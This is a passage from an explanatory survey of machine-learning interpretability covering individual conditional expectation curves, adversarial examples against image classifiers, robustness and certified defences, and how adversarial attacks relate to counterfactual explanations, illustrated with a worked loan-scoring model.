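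One example uses data from the 156 patients in a depression trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. A Bayesian ensemble of decision trees predicted each patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale after 15 weeks, using the treatment and 37 other variables. On average, switching the treatment made no difference to the predicted score, but for individual patients the predicted difference ranged from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better results for married patients on cognitive therapy and for unmarried patients on paroxetine.

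A clinician would want to know about a difference of 3 points, but the model explained only about 40% of the variation in scores, even among the patients it was trained on. With 156 patients and 38 variables, some of the spread could easily be noise.

The white wine data set is larger, with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score from blind tastings for each of 5,000 Portuguese wines. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small neural network on it and varied the pH. The average predicted score rose steadily with pH. The curves for wines high in alcohol mostly followed this pattern, while many curves for wines low in alcohol fell and then turned upwards. No low-alcohol wines in the data had a pH in the range where the curves turned upwards, so the model was extrapolating there. Marking each wine's actual pH on its curve shows this, as marking the actual values did in the simulation with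 two variables that were never both positive. Across the full range of pH, the predicted scores changed by roughly 40% of the range of observed scores.

#### Testing whether the interaction is real

Non-parallel curves prove that the model contains an interaction, but the learning algorithm may have picked it up from noise. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues adapted a procedure that works like a police lineup:

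1. Fit an additive model to the data, with one part for the feature of interest and another for all the other features.
2. Create new outcomes by adding randomly rearranged errors to this model's predictions. The feature of interest has no interactions in the new data.
3. Train the original algorithm on the new outcomes and draw the ICE plot.
4. Repeat until there are 19 such plots, and place the real one among them at random.

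If there is no real interaction, a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot, so a correct choice is significant at the 5% level. The viewer must not have seen the real plot before. In the depression data, the real plot was clearly identifiable. In the wine data, it was one of the two most extreme plots but easy to confuse with the other, and Goldstein and colleagues call this modest evidence. The original plot of the wine curves looked convincing, so this result is a useful warning against relying on such a plot alone.

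The same caution applies to recent medical studies that draw one curve per patient. *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Dengue Recovery Duration* reports that average predicted recovery time increases with age, but individual curves vary considerably, particularly among younger patients. It interprets this variation as a sign that age interacts with other factors. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, warn that such variation can also come from noise, overfitting or limited data.

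### One case on every feature

The studies described so far plot curves for many cases on one feature, which shows how the model treats that feature in general. Explaining a single prediction requires plotting one case's curves for every feature, as with the loan applicant's three curves. Goldstein and colleagues mention this use only in their closing discussion, as a possibility they had not explored.

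*Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter in a textbook on model explanation, applies the method to Henry, a 47-year-old man who travelled first class on the Titanic. A random forest gives him a 24.6% chance of survival. If only his class changes, the prediction is 5.4% in second class, 10.0% in third class and 45.4% as a member of the deck crew, though a crew member is unlikely to have paid Henry's fare. The age curve rises substantially once his age falls below about 13. In a logistic regression trained for the same task, the rise begins below 20. Comparing two models' curves for the same case shows where their predictions would differ, even if their predictions for the actual case are close.

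Padmanabhan and colleagues combine the curves with Shapley values. They trained a random forest on 1,189 heart disease records with 11 features and picked one person, Patient 22, whose predicted risk was 0.19 below average. Chest pain type had the largest negative Shapley value, −0.15. The patient's ICE curve for chest pain rises sharply between type 3 (pain unrelated to angina) and type 4 (no symptoms). A doctor can learn from the Shapley value that this patient's type of pain lowered the prediction compared with other patients, but needs the curve to see which type would have raised it. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test the model on separate data, so the example only demonstrates the methods.

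ICE curves can also help investigate errors. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for presurgical differentiation of Hürthle cell carcinoma and adenoma*, studied 554 patients with a type of thyroid tumour that doctors find hard to classify as benign or malignant before surgery. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.911, against 0.746 for logistic regression (the AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one). They drew ICE curves for individual patients the model had misclassified. Such a curve shows whether changing one measurement would have corrected the prediction, and by how much it would have to change. This can help identify a measurement worth repeating. The curve can't guide treatment, because changing the model's input doesn't change the tumour.

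### What a single curve cannot show

Each curve starts from the actual case and changes only one feature, so it can't show what happens when two features change together. On the loan applicant's curves, the score rises to 1.6 with a +1 contract and to 2.2 with a loan length of −0.4. But with both changes, the bank would refuse the loan. The score would be 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.4) × 1 = −0.2, because short loans raise the score only on a −1 contract.

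A surface that varies both features at once would show this. Each pair of features needs its own surface, so the loan model needs 3 and a model with 100 features needs 4,950. Surfaces for several cases would also hide one another if plotted together. There is no practical chart for varying three or more features at once.

Even a plot of one feature becomes crowded when it shows many cases. The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* suggests using transparent lines or plotting a random sample of the curves. Explaining a single case can take many charts, one for each feature, so the analyst needs a way to decide which to look at first. Features with many unordered categories, such as postcodes, are also awkward to plot because their values have no natural order on the horizontal axis.

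*Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) notes that such a curve can give a complete picture of a model with one input and a good local approximation with two, but is much less informative with many. An image of 256 by 256 pixels would need 65,536 curves. Most would be nearly flat, because changing one pixel's brightness while its neighbours stay the same rarely affects a classifier's prediction. Words have no numerical scale along which to vary them. The analyst can delete or replace a word, but this produces a list of predictions for different sentences, and a line through them would be meaningless.

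Correlated features cause trouble here too, since none of the three grids in the lecture slides prevents impossible inputs.

### Reducing a curve to a number

A Shapley value is a single number, so an analyst can rank features by it. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, summarize ICE curves as numbers that can also be used to rank features. They take the standard deviation of the predictions along each curve, which is large when changing the feature changes the prediction a lot. The average of these standard deviations over all cases measures the feature's importance, and their spread between cases is meant to indicate interactions.

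They tried this on the formula from Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, using 10,000 curves. An older measure takes the standard deviation of the partial dependence instead.

| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From partial dependence | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Average over ICE curves | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Spread between ICE curves | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.449 |

The older measure ranks X1 first, although X1 has by far the weakest effect. The ICE measure corrects this. But the spread for X2 is 0 even though its effect changes direction depending on X3, because a line with a slope of +5 varies as much as one with a slope of −5. Palar and colleagues point out this limitation and recommend looking at the curves as well.

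They also calculate the correlation between each curve and the partial dependence. If this correlation varies a lot between cases, the average curve is a poor guide to individual cases. In a model of fatigue in a wind turbine, the standard deviation of the correlation was 0.058 for wind speed and 0.275 for wind direction, so the average curve represents individual cases much better for wind speed. The correlation is undefined when the partial dependence is perfectly flat, as it is for length in the loan model, even though that is when the individual curves are needed most.

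The same calculation works for a single case. Along the loan applicant's own curves, with the grid values distributed as in the population, the standard deviations are 1.15 for income, 1.73 for length and 0.6 for contract type. Length therefore ranks first, whereas the applicant's Shapley values put income first by a wide margin. The rankings differ because the standard deviation measures how far the score could move if a feature took other values, while the Shapley value measures how the applicant's actual value compares with the population, and a loan length of 0.2 is close to the average. The standard deviation also omits the direction of the effect and the point where the decision switches, two of the main reasons to draw the curve.

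### The model's response and the world's

An ICE curve shows exactly how the model responds to a different input. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* warns against reading the curve as a forecast of what would happen to the person if the feature changed, and gives the example of a survival model for lung cancer patients. Changing the treatment in the input shows how the predicted survival changes, but estimating how the patient's actual survival would change requires a causal model.

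One reason for the difference is that changing one feature can change others. Suppose that, unlike in the loan example, people who earn more choose shorter loans. If the applicant's income rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the curve gives a score of 0.8, but the score is 1.1 if the applicant also shortens the loan from 0.2 to 0.1. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that ICE curves correspond to the natural direct effect in causal analysis, in which the other features stay at the values they would have had without the change. It also introduces curves for the total effect, which let the other features respond but require a causal model of how the features influence one another.

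Even a correct prediction of the new score would describe only the model's output. Models learn from associations, which can be misleading about causes. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a 2015 study of a medical risk model that learned to predict fewer complications for patients with asthma. The model did not account for the more aggressive care these patients usually received. Changing a patient's record from "no asthma" to "asthma" lowers the risk such a model predicts. The resulting curve describes the model correctly, but a doctor who took it as medical advice might give asthma patients less care.

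Partial dependence estimates a causal effect under a condition that Zhao and Hastie set out in 2021 and *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* repeats. The other features in the model must satisfy the back-door criterion. Roughly, they must account for everything that influences both the feature being varied and the outcome, and must not include anything that the varied feature affects. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that the model must be close to the true relationship, and that someone must know enough about the causes involved to check the condition.

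A clinical trial is the most favourable setting for interpreting these curves causally. If chance alone decides who gets which treatment, nothing else can influence both the treatment and the outcome, so the flat average in the depression data can be read as an estimate of the average treatment effect. An individual patient's curve is less reliable, because it depends on the model having learned how the effect differs between patients. Also, nobody assigned marital status at random, so married patients may differ from unmarried ones in other ways that explain why the model predicts better results for them on cognitive therapy.

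## Adversarial examples: the smallest change that flips the decision

ICE curves change one feature at a time, but the search for an adversarial example may change all of them at once.

### The search as an optimisation problem

Let x be the original input and δ the change, with one number per feature. The problem is to

minimise size(δ), subject to decision(x + δ) ≠ decision(x)

A targeted search replaces the condition with decision(x + δ) = l, where l is a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich". Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, points out that one can instead limit the size of the change and look for the change within that limit that pushes the prediction furthest towards the wrong answer. Some features may have to stay fixed. A malware writer, for instance, can't alter the parts of the code that do the damage.

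In the loan example, contract type is off limits because it can't change by a small amount. With x3 held at −1, the score is 2·x1 − 3·x2 and the decision boundary is a straight line. The applicant (income 0.5, length 0.2) scores 0.4, so the change has to lower the score by that much. Which change is the smallest depends on the measure of size:

| Measure of size | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Size |
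|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | income down to 0.3, or length up to 1/3 | 1 feature |
| Sum of the changes | length up to 1/3 | 0.133 |
| Euclidean distance | income down to 0.438 and length up to 0.292 | 0.111 |
| Largest single change | income down to 0.42 and length up to 0.28 | 0.08 |

With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the shortest route to a line meets it at a right angle, so each feature changes in proportion to its coefficient. If income falls by 2t and length rises by 3t, the score falls by 4t + 9t = 13t. Setting 13t equal to 0.4 gives t ≈ 0.031 and the point (0.438, 0.292). If distance is instead the largest change to any single feature, changing one feature less than the other doesn't reduce it, so income falls and length rises by the same step ε. The score then falls by 2ε + 3ε = 5ε, and ε = 0.08 is enough. The score at each of these points is exactly 0, and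 any slightly larger step makes it negative.

In an image, these measures produce changes that look very different. The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes an attack that can fool an image classifier by changing a single pixel by as much as necessary. Limiting the largest change to any one pixel instead spreads a faint disturbance over the whole picture. Image researchers mostly use Euclidean distance or the largest change, while earlier work on computer security often added up the changes. Vorobeychik attributes this difference mainly to research conventions.

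The nearest boundary point also depends on the units. Suppose the bank counts any change in length double when it measures Euclidean distance. The nearest boundary point is then (0.372, 0.248), and the lower income accounts for 0.256 of the 0.4 drop in the score, compared with only 0.123 in the original units. Income now accounts for most of the drop instead of length, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

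### Two classic constructions

The boundary of an image classifier has no simple equation, so the search has to be numerical. A strict condition on the label is hard to handle, so Szegedy and colleagues, who measured size by Euclidean distance, made it part of the quantity to be minimised:

minimise c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, l), with all pixel values of x + δ between 0 and 1

The loss is small when the network assigns the altered image to l, and the constant c sets how heavily distance from the original image is penalised. If c is too high, the image hardly changes and keeps its label, while a value that is too low changes the image more than necessary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes how the procedure tries different values of c to find the closest image that the network assigns to l. The paper also introduced stronger attacks for three measures of size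 (the number of pixels changed, Euclidean distance and the largest change), which broke a defence that had withstood earlier attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a much cheaper construction, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss, which measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about an input x with the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to x shows, for each pixel, whether brightening that pixel would increase the loss. The method keeps only the gradient's sign and brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, ε. It needs only one gradient calculation, but because the attacker sets ε in advance, the change may be larger than necessary or too small to flip the label.

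For the loan applicant, the method lowers income by ε and raises length by ε, which is the equal-step solution in the table. In a linear model like this one, no other change with the same largest step changes the output more. In a neural network the method is an approximation, but often a good one. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. With a step of 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read these digits, because each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink.

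Newer attacks often take repeated, smaller gradient steps and bring the change to the image back within the size limit after each one. Vorobeychik notes that local search can work well for features that aren't continuous, such as words. None of these methods is certain to find the closest point on a network's boundary, and *DeepFool* (2015) showed that imprecise searches can lead to misleading conclusions about how robust a model is.

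### What the altered applicant reveals

The smallest change measures how close the applicant is to a refusal. The score of 0.4 can't do this alone, because if both coefficients were ten times as large, an applicant with the same score would be ten times closer to the boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lipschitz Thinking* that for neural networks, too, a large gap between the winning score and the runner-up is no evidence of robustness unless one also knows how steeply the scores can change.

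The altered input also shows the direction of the change, here a lower income and a longer loan. The applicant's ICE curves cross the boundary only after income has fallen by 0.2 or length has risen by 0.133. When both change together, a fall of 0.062 and a rise of 0.092 are enough, so the applicant is closer to a refusal than either curve suggests. Length accounts for 0.277 of the 0.4 drop, more than income does.

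The smallest change doesn't show why the score is high or low. Another applicant on a −1 contract, with an income of 0.95 and a loan length of 0.5, also scores 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4. The smallest change in income and length that reaches the boundary is the same for both applicants. Yet the Shapley values are 1.0, −0.3 and −0.3 for the original applicant and 1.9, −0.75 and −0.75 for the other, whose very high income makes up for a long loan.

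The search also doesn't show how features behave elsewhere. A reader can't tell from the point (0.438, 0.292) that a longer loan would raise the score on a +1 contract. The change doesn't include contract type, although contract type determines whether the length has to go up or down.

### Why tiny changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, not because they are too non-linear, as some researchers had suspected. If a linear model has n features and its coefficients have an average size of m, changing each feature by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε·m·n. For the loan applicant this is 0.08 × 2.5 × 2 = 0.4. With 200 features, the same average coefficient and the same score, steps of 0.0008 would be enough to flip the decision. An image has thousands of pixels, so changes that are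 invisible in each pixel can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

This explains why even simple linear classifiers are vulnerable, and why a method that treats the network as linear works so well. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. Many networks are made up of a large number of linear pieces, and the paper found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with more pieces along the line between them than along a line in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation. The result does rule out that the network is strictly linear between the two images, but the network could still be roughly linear, because the number of pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes from one to the next.

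Linearity also leaves open why training produces a model that is sensitive in these directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the model has learned real patterns that people can't see. They describe a pattern as a function g of the whole input, and the label y as +1 or −1. The pattern is useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

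useful: E[ y·g(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y·g(x + δ) ] > 0

Ordinary training rewards any useful pattern, including one that a tiny change can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. To show that they carry real information, they ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat".
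2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing, even though the images labelled "cat" in its training data didn't look like cats to people. In a harder version, each class was always relabelled as the same other class, so the visible patterns consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network trained on those images still got 43.7% right. This is strong evidence that adversarial changes can contain patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary images. It also explains why an image that fools one network often fools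 others, since networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same patterns.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Later evidence confirms that some adversarial examples don't work this way, and Ilyas and colleagues didn't claim that they all do. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. If an altered image also changes the copies' predictions, it probably uses a pattern in the data that all of them have learned. If their predictions hardly change, the image exploits a quirk of the original network.

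Crawford and colleagues then repeated the relabelling experiment. A new network trained on altered images made in the usual way got 62.0% of ordinary photographs right. A network trained on images designed to fool only the original network learned almost nothing and got 11.3% right. The mix of the two kinds depended on the size of the change. When each pixel value could change by up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful alterations had little effect on the copies (less than a tenth of the typical difference between photographs of the two classes). At 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect.

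The smallest changes are the most likely to depend on quirks of a single network. Such a change is still accurate about that network's decision boundary, but it may no longer flip the decision after the network is retrained from a different starting point.

Recent work proposes superposition as a mechanism for adversarial examples. Superposition means that a network represents more patterns than it has dimensions, so the patterns overlap. ResNet-18, for example, has to tell 1,000 classes apart using 512 numbers. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that this overlap does little harm on natural images because few patterns are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial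 examples.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this mechanism with the account by Ilyas and colleagues. It argues that when a network learns to resist attacks, it drops the non-robust patterns, so fewer patterns have to share the space. On a synthetic dataset where the researchers had chosen the non-robust patterns in advance, the network dropped exactly those. The explanations are therefore largely compatible, since near-linear behaviour explains how tiny steps add up, and the learned patterns and their overlap explain the directions in which they do.

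### Robust models and readable gradients

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training. At each step, the training program alters the training images to make the model's error as large as possible within a limit on the size of the change, then adjusts the model to get the altered images right. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the fast gradient sign method, their digit classifier's error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also noticed that the weights had become easier to interpret.

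Gradients change in a similar way. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise, while those of robust ones often show recognisable shapes. Ilyas and colleagues studied a simple case with two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre, and proved that robust training can align the gradient more closely with the line joining the two centres. Following the gradient then makes an input look more like a typical member of the other class.

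A readable gradient from a robust model describes that model, so it can't explain the prediction of an ordinary model trained on the same data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a model relies on patterns people can't see, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. On this view, getting readable explanations requires training the model differently.

Readable gradients don't mean that a robust model classifies images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that two robust classifiers labelled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. None of the four classifiers in the study matched people's choices noticeably more often than the others, with rates between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average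 had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers.

A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images were still unusually difficult, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

### How robust image classifiers are in 2026

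Thousands of papers have proposed defences or attacks, and many defences have looked stronger than they were. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests models with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10 and allows every pixel value to change by up to 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best result as 75.28% correct under attack, from a model that gets 93.6% of unaltered images right. ImageNet is a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. On it, the most robust of the four classifiers Reznik and colleagues used to generate their images gets 79.7% of unaltered images right and 62.3% under attack, with a limit of 4/255.

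Making a model robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

Larger models and more data may not close the remaining gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolated from existing models and predicted that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90%. People also scored around 90% on the attacked images, because about one in ten no longer matched its original label. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful chips then available.

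All these scores could fall if someone finds a better attack. Certified methods avoid this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the decision. Brau and colleagues explain how to do this with a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast a model's scores can change as the input changes. For Euclidean distance, the guaranteed radius is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L·√2)

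For a model with a single score and a threshold at 0, like the loan model, the guaranteed radius is the size of the score divided by L. With contract type fixed, L is √13, so the applicant's guaranteed radius is 0.4/√13 = 0.111. This equals the actual distance to the boundary because the boundary is straight. For a neural network, the guaranteed radius is usually smaller than the actual distance.

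*LipNeXt* (2026) scaled this approach to networks with billions of parameters and improved on earlier certified models in nearly every comparison. The largest Euclidean distance it reports for CIFAR-10 is 108/255, or about 0.42. Changing every pixel value by 8/255, as the RobustBench test allows, amounts to a distance of about 1.7, so the guarantees cover much smaller changes than the attacks use. The guarantees also apply to wrong decisions, so a classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat may provably make the same mistake on every nearby image.

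## When an adversarial example counts as an explanation

A bank that refuses a loan can search for the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval, and give the applicant the result as a counterfactual explanation. A fraudster can run nearly the same search to find out what to put on the form. Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by solving

minimise (f(x′) − s)² + λ·d(x, x′)

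where f(x′) is the score of the altered case, s is the score it should reach, d is its distance from the original, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts. The formula that Szegedy and colleagues used to make a network see ostriches has the same two parts: a penalty for missing the desired result and a penalty for moving away from the original. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name". Yet people treat one as a reason and the other as a deception.

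### How closely the two searches agree

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when particular methods give the same answer. One of their comparisons is between Wachter's method and DeepFool, an attack that treats the model as linear around the current input and steps straight towards the boundary. For a linear score with coefficients w and Euclidean distance, the changes simplify to

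Wachter: δ = w · (s − f(x)) / (‖w‖² + λ)

DeepFool: δ = w · (0 − f(x)) / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Both changes point in the same direction. If the target score s is 0, they become identical as λ approaches 0.

The approved loan applicant scores 0.4. With the contract type fixed at −1, the coefficients of income and length are 2 and −3, so ‖w‖² is 13. DeepFool lowers income by 0.062 and raises length by 0.092, reaching the nearest boundary point found earlier. Wachter's method with λ = 1 lowers income by 0.057 and raises length by 0.086, stopping just short of the boundary with a score of 0.029. With λ = 0.01, the remaining score is 0.0003.

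Pawelczyk and colleagues prove a similar result for the Euclidean attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which also moves the input along w in a linear model. They also derive upper limits on the distance between the methods' results when the settings don't match. No pair of results in their experiments exceeded these limits, but the limits can be very loose. For the loan applicant and λ = 1, the limit for Wachter's method and DeepFool is 1.33, while the actual distance is 0.008. As λ approaches 0, the limit grows even though the results converge. The proof that the methods coincide is therefore more informative than the limits.

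Another pair of methods uses a generative model, which has learned from data what realistic cases look like. Both methods convert the case into the generative model's compressed description, alter that description until the decision flips, and convert it back. C-CHVAE produces counterfactual explanations this way, and NAE produces "natural" adversarial examples. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and may change every feature.

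The experiments used data on the incomes of 48,842 adults, on 10,000 defendants released on bail and on 1,000 German credit applications. For the first two datasets, Pawelczyk and colleagues report how closely the methods agreed on which features to change most, measured by rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

| Methods compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Wachter's method and the two gradient-based attacks | 0.88 to 0.97 |
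| C-CHVAE and NAE | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| one method that uses a generative model and one that doesn't | 0.57 to 0.86 |

Each row compares a counterfactual method with an attack. How closely they agree depends on whether both must stay near realistic cases. For a fair comparison, the experiments let every feature change. Tools that advise applicants usually hold features such as age and race fixed, so agreement may be lower in practice.

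### Where to draw the line

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples don't serve as explanations. Researchers who study attacks use distance measures that favour small changes to many features, while a good explanation changes only a few. Adversarial images also lie outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible alternative to the original.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. An attack on a single pixel changes as few features as possible and still explains nothing to the person looking at the picture. Altered images are also still misclassified after someone prints them and photographs the printout, so they can occur in the world.

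Browne and Swift think the difference is in what the changed features mean. An applicant knows what an income is, but the redness of one pixel doesn't explain why a classifier labelled a photo "building". They suggest that image explanations would work if researchers knew what a network's internal units represent. In their invented example, the classifier chose "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps was only weakly active, and would have chosen "car" if the unit had been more active. Real units often don't have a single meaning. For example, researchers have found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

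This account explains why a changed pixel is unhelpful, but not which changes are deceptive. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming to have two more pets than she has. This change deceives the bank even though everyone understands what a number of pets is.

The definition in the textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples*, counterfactuals meant to deceive, draws the line by purpose. This matches how people use the words. But a fraudster and an engineer looking for bugs could run the same search and get the same altered input, and Freiesleben argues that a definition shouldn't depend on what someone intends to do with it. Freiesleben's own definitions, for an original input x, are these:

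- An alternative is any input x′ with decision(x′) ≠ decision(x).
- An ε-alternative is an alternative at a distance of less than ε from x.
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An input is misclassified if the model's decision differs from the true label.
- An adversarial is an ε-alternative that is misclassified.

A counterfactual explanation is then a counterfactual presented in a form that a person can understand.

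The main argument for distinguishing counterfactuals from adversarial examples is a thought experiment about a classifier that is never wrong. It still has decision boundaries, so one can find the image closest to a given 3 that it classifies as a 9. That image is a counterfactual, but a classifier that makes no mistakes has no adversarial examples. The two concepts therefore can't be the same, although one input can be an example of both.

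Freiesleben considers closeness a less important difference. An attack still works if it changes more than necessary, but an explanation that does so may include a change that had no effect on the decision, such as a different gender, and the applicant would mistake it for a cause.

These definitions also help explain why the same formula tends to produce explanations for loans and attacks for images. Training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different decision is therefore likely to lie in a region that the training data didn't cover, where the model is unreliable. Such an input is dangerous because it often still looks realistic. When there are only a few meaningful features, as in loan decisions, models tend to extrapolate better, and changing one or two features is less likely to break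 the relationships between them.

#### When there is no true label

The misclassification test is easy to apply to a photograph of a dog but much harder to apply to a loan decision. Browne and Swift point out that a label such as "tennis ball" is right or wrong whatever the model predicts, whereas a loan decision creates the outcome, so it has no independent truth to match. A bank could use repayment as the true label, but it observes repayment only for the loans it grants.

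Suppose the approved applicant's income falls to 0.43 and the loan length rises to 0.30. The score is 0.86 − 0.90 = −0.04, so the bank refuses. The altered application is adversarial only if that refusal is a mistake, for instance because this person would have repaid. If people with this income and loan length are bad risks, the refusal is correct. We can't tell which is true from the model or the three numbers.

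An applicant with a contract value of −1, an income of 0.2 and a loan length of 0.2 scores −0.2 and is refused. If the applicant falsely reports an income of 0.31, the score rises to 0.02 and the bank approves the loan. Someone else could truthfully report the same three numbers. Freiesleben attaches the true label to the input, but the pets example counts as an attack only because the form contains false information about the person. For self-reported data, the definition needs a true label for the person as well as for the numbers.

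*Counterfactual Training* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a counterfactual with an imperceptibly small change, without requiring that the model misclassify it. This definition is practical for training because nobody has to label the altered inputs. The training method searches for counterfactuals and uses the one with the largest change within a size limit as an adversarial example. The paper reports that models trained this way are more robust and have more plausible counterfactuals. But under this definition, a tiny change that correctly moves a borderline applicant across the decision boundary is also adversarial.

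Freiesleben's test seems better for deciding whether a model has made a mistake, provided that there is a correct answer. Browne and Swift's emphasis on meaning is more useful for judging whether the altered input helps anyone understand the model's decision.

### From a flipped decision to usable advice

For the refused applicant, the nearest boundary point by Euclidean distance has an income of 0.231 and a loan length of 0.154. An answer that changes both features by small amounts is accurate but awkward to act on. Researchers therefore add constraints to the search.

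To favor adversarial examples that change few features, Wachter and colleagues divide the size of each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies, and add up the results instead of using Euclidean distance. Income and length vary equally in the loan population, so the smallest total change that gets the loan approved changes only length, which has the larger coefficient. The bank would approve the loan if its length were just under 0.133. Other methods explicitly limit how many features may change.

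**Actionability.** The applicant can ask for a shorter loan today. An income above 0.3 would also be enough but may be out of reach, and no one can become younger. The simplest remedy is to search only over features the applicant can change, and Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their analysis still works if one takes the gradient only for those features.

A method can keep the new input plausible by penalising its distance from the closest training case, or by requiring a path to it through regions with plenty of data. It can also use a causal model, so that changing one feature changes whatever depends on it. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) applies the strictest requirement, that the counterfactual be the nearest training case with a different label. Such a case is certain to be realistic, but it may be far from the original input and differ in many features.

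Even an actionable change describes only the model's response. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant works for five years to reach the required salary, but the bank then refuses her because of her age or because it has switched to a different model.

These constraints don't rule out deception, because an attacker may also prefer a realistic input, which attracts less suspicion, and may want to change as few entries on a form as possible. Freiesleben cites attacks on tabular data that target features experts consider irrelevant to the decision. An applicant who wants advice needs a feature that can really change, whereas one who wants to cheat looks for a feature the bank won't check.

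### Turning an attack on a face into an explanation

Actionability and sparsity are easy to express when the features are income and loan length, but with photographs it is hard to get any change that a person can see and name. Attacks on robust classifiers often produce such changes, but making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy, and the explanation then applies to the robust classifier rather than the original one.

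Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, leave the classifier as it is and put a filter in front of it. The filter is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To change a face from "young" to "old", the method works as follows:

1. Add some noise to the image and let the diffusion model remove it. This wipes out the fine patterns that ordinary attacks exploit and pulls the image towards realistic faces.
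2. Give the filtered image to the classifier and calculate how the original pixels should change to make "old" more likely.
3. Change the pixels a little in that direction, and repeat the filtering and the attack for 50 steps.
4. Mark the regions that changed most. Let the diffusion model blend the new content into those regions, and restore the rest of the original photograph.

The search in steps 1 to 3 solves

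minimise loss(F(x′), y′) + λ·d(x′, x)

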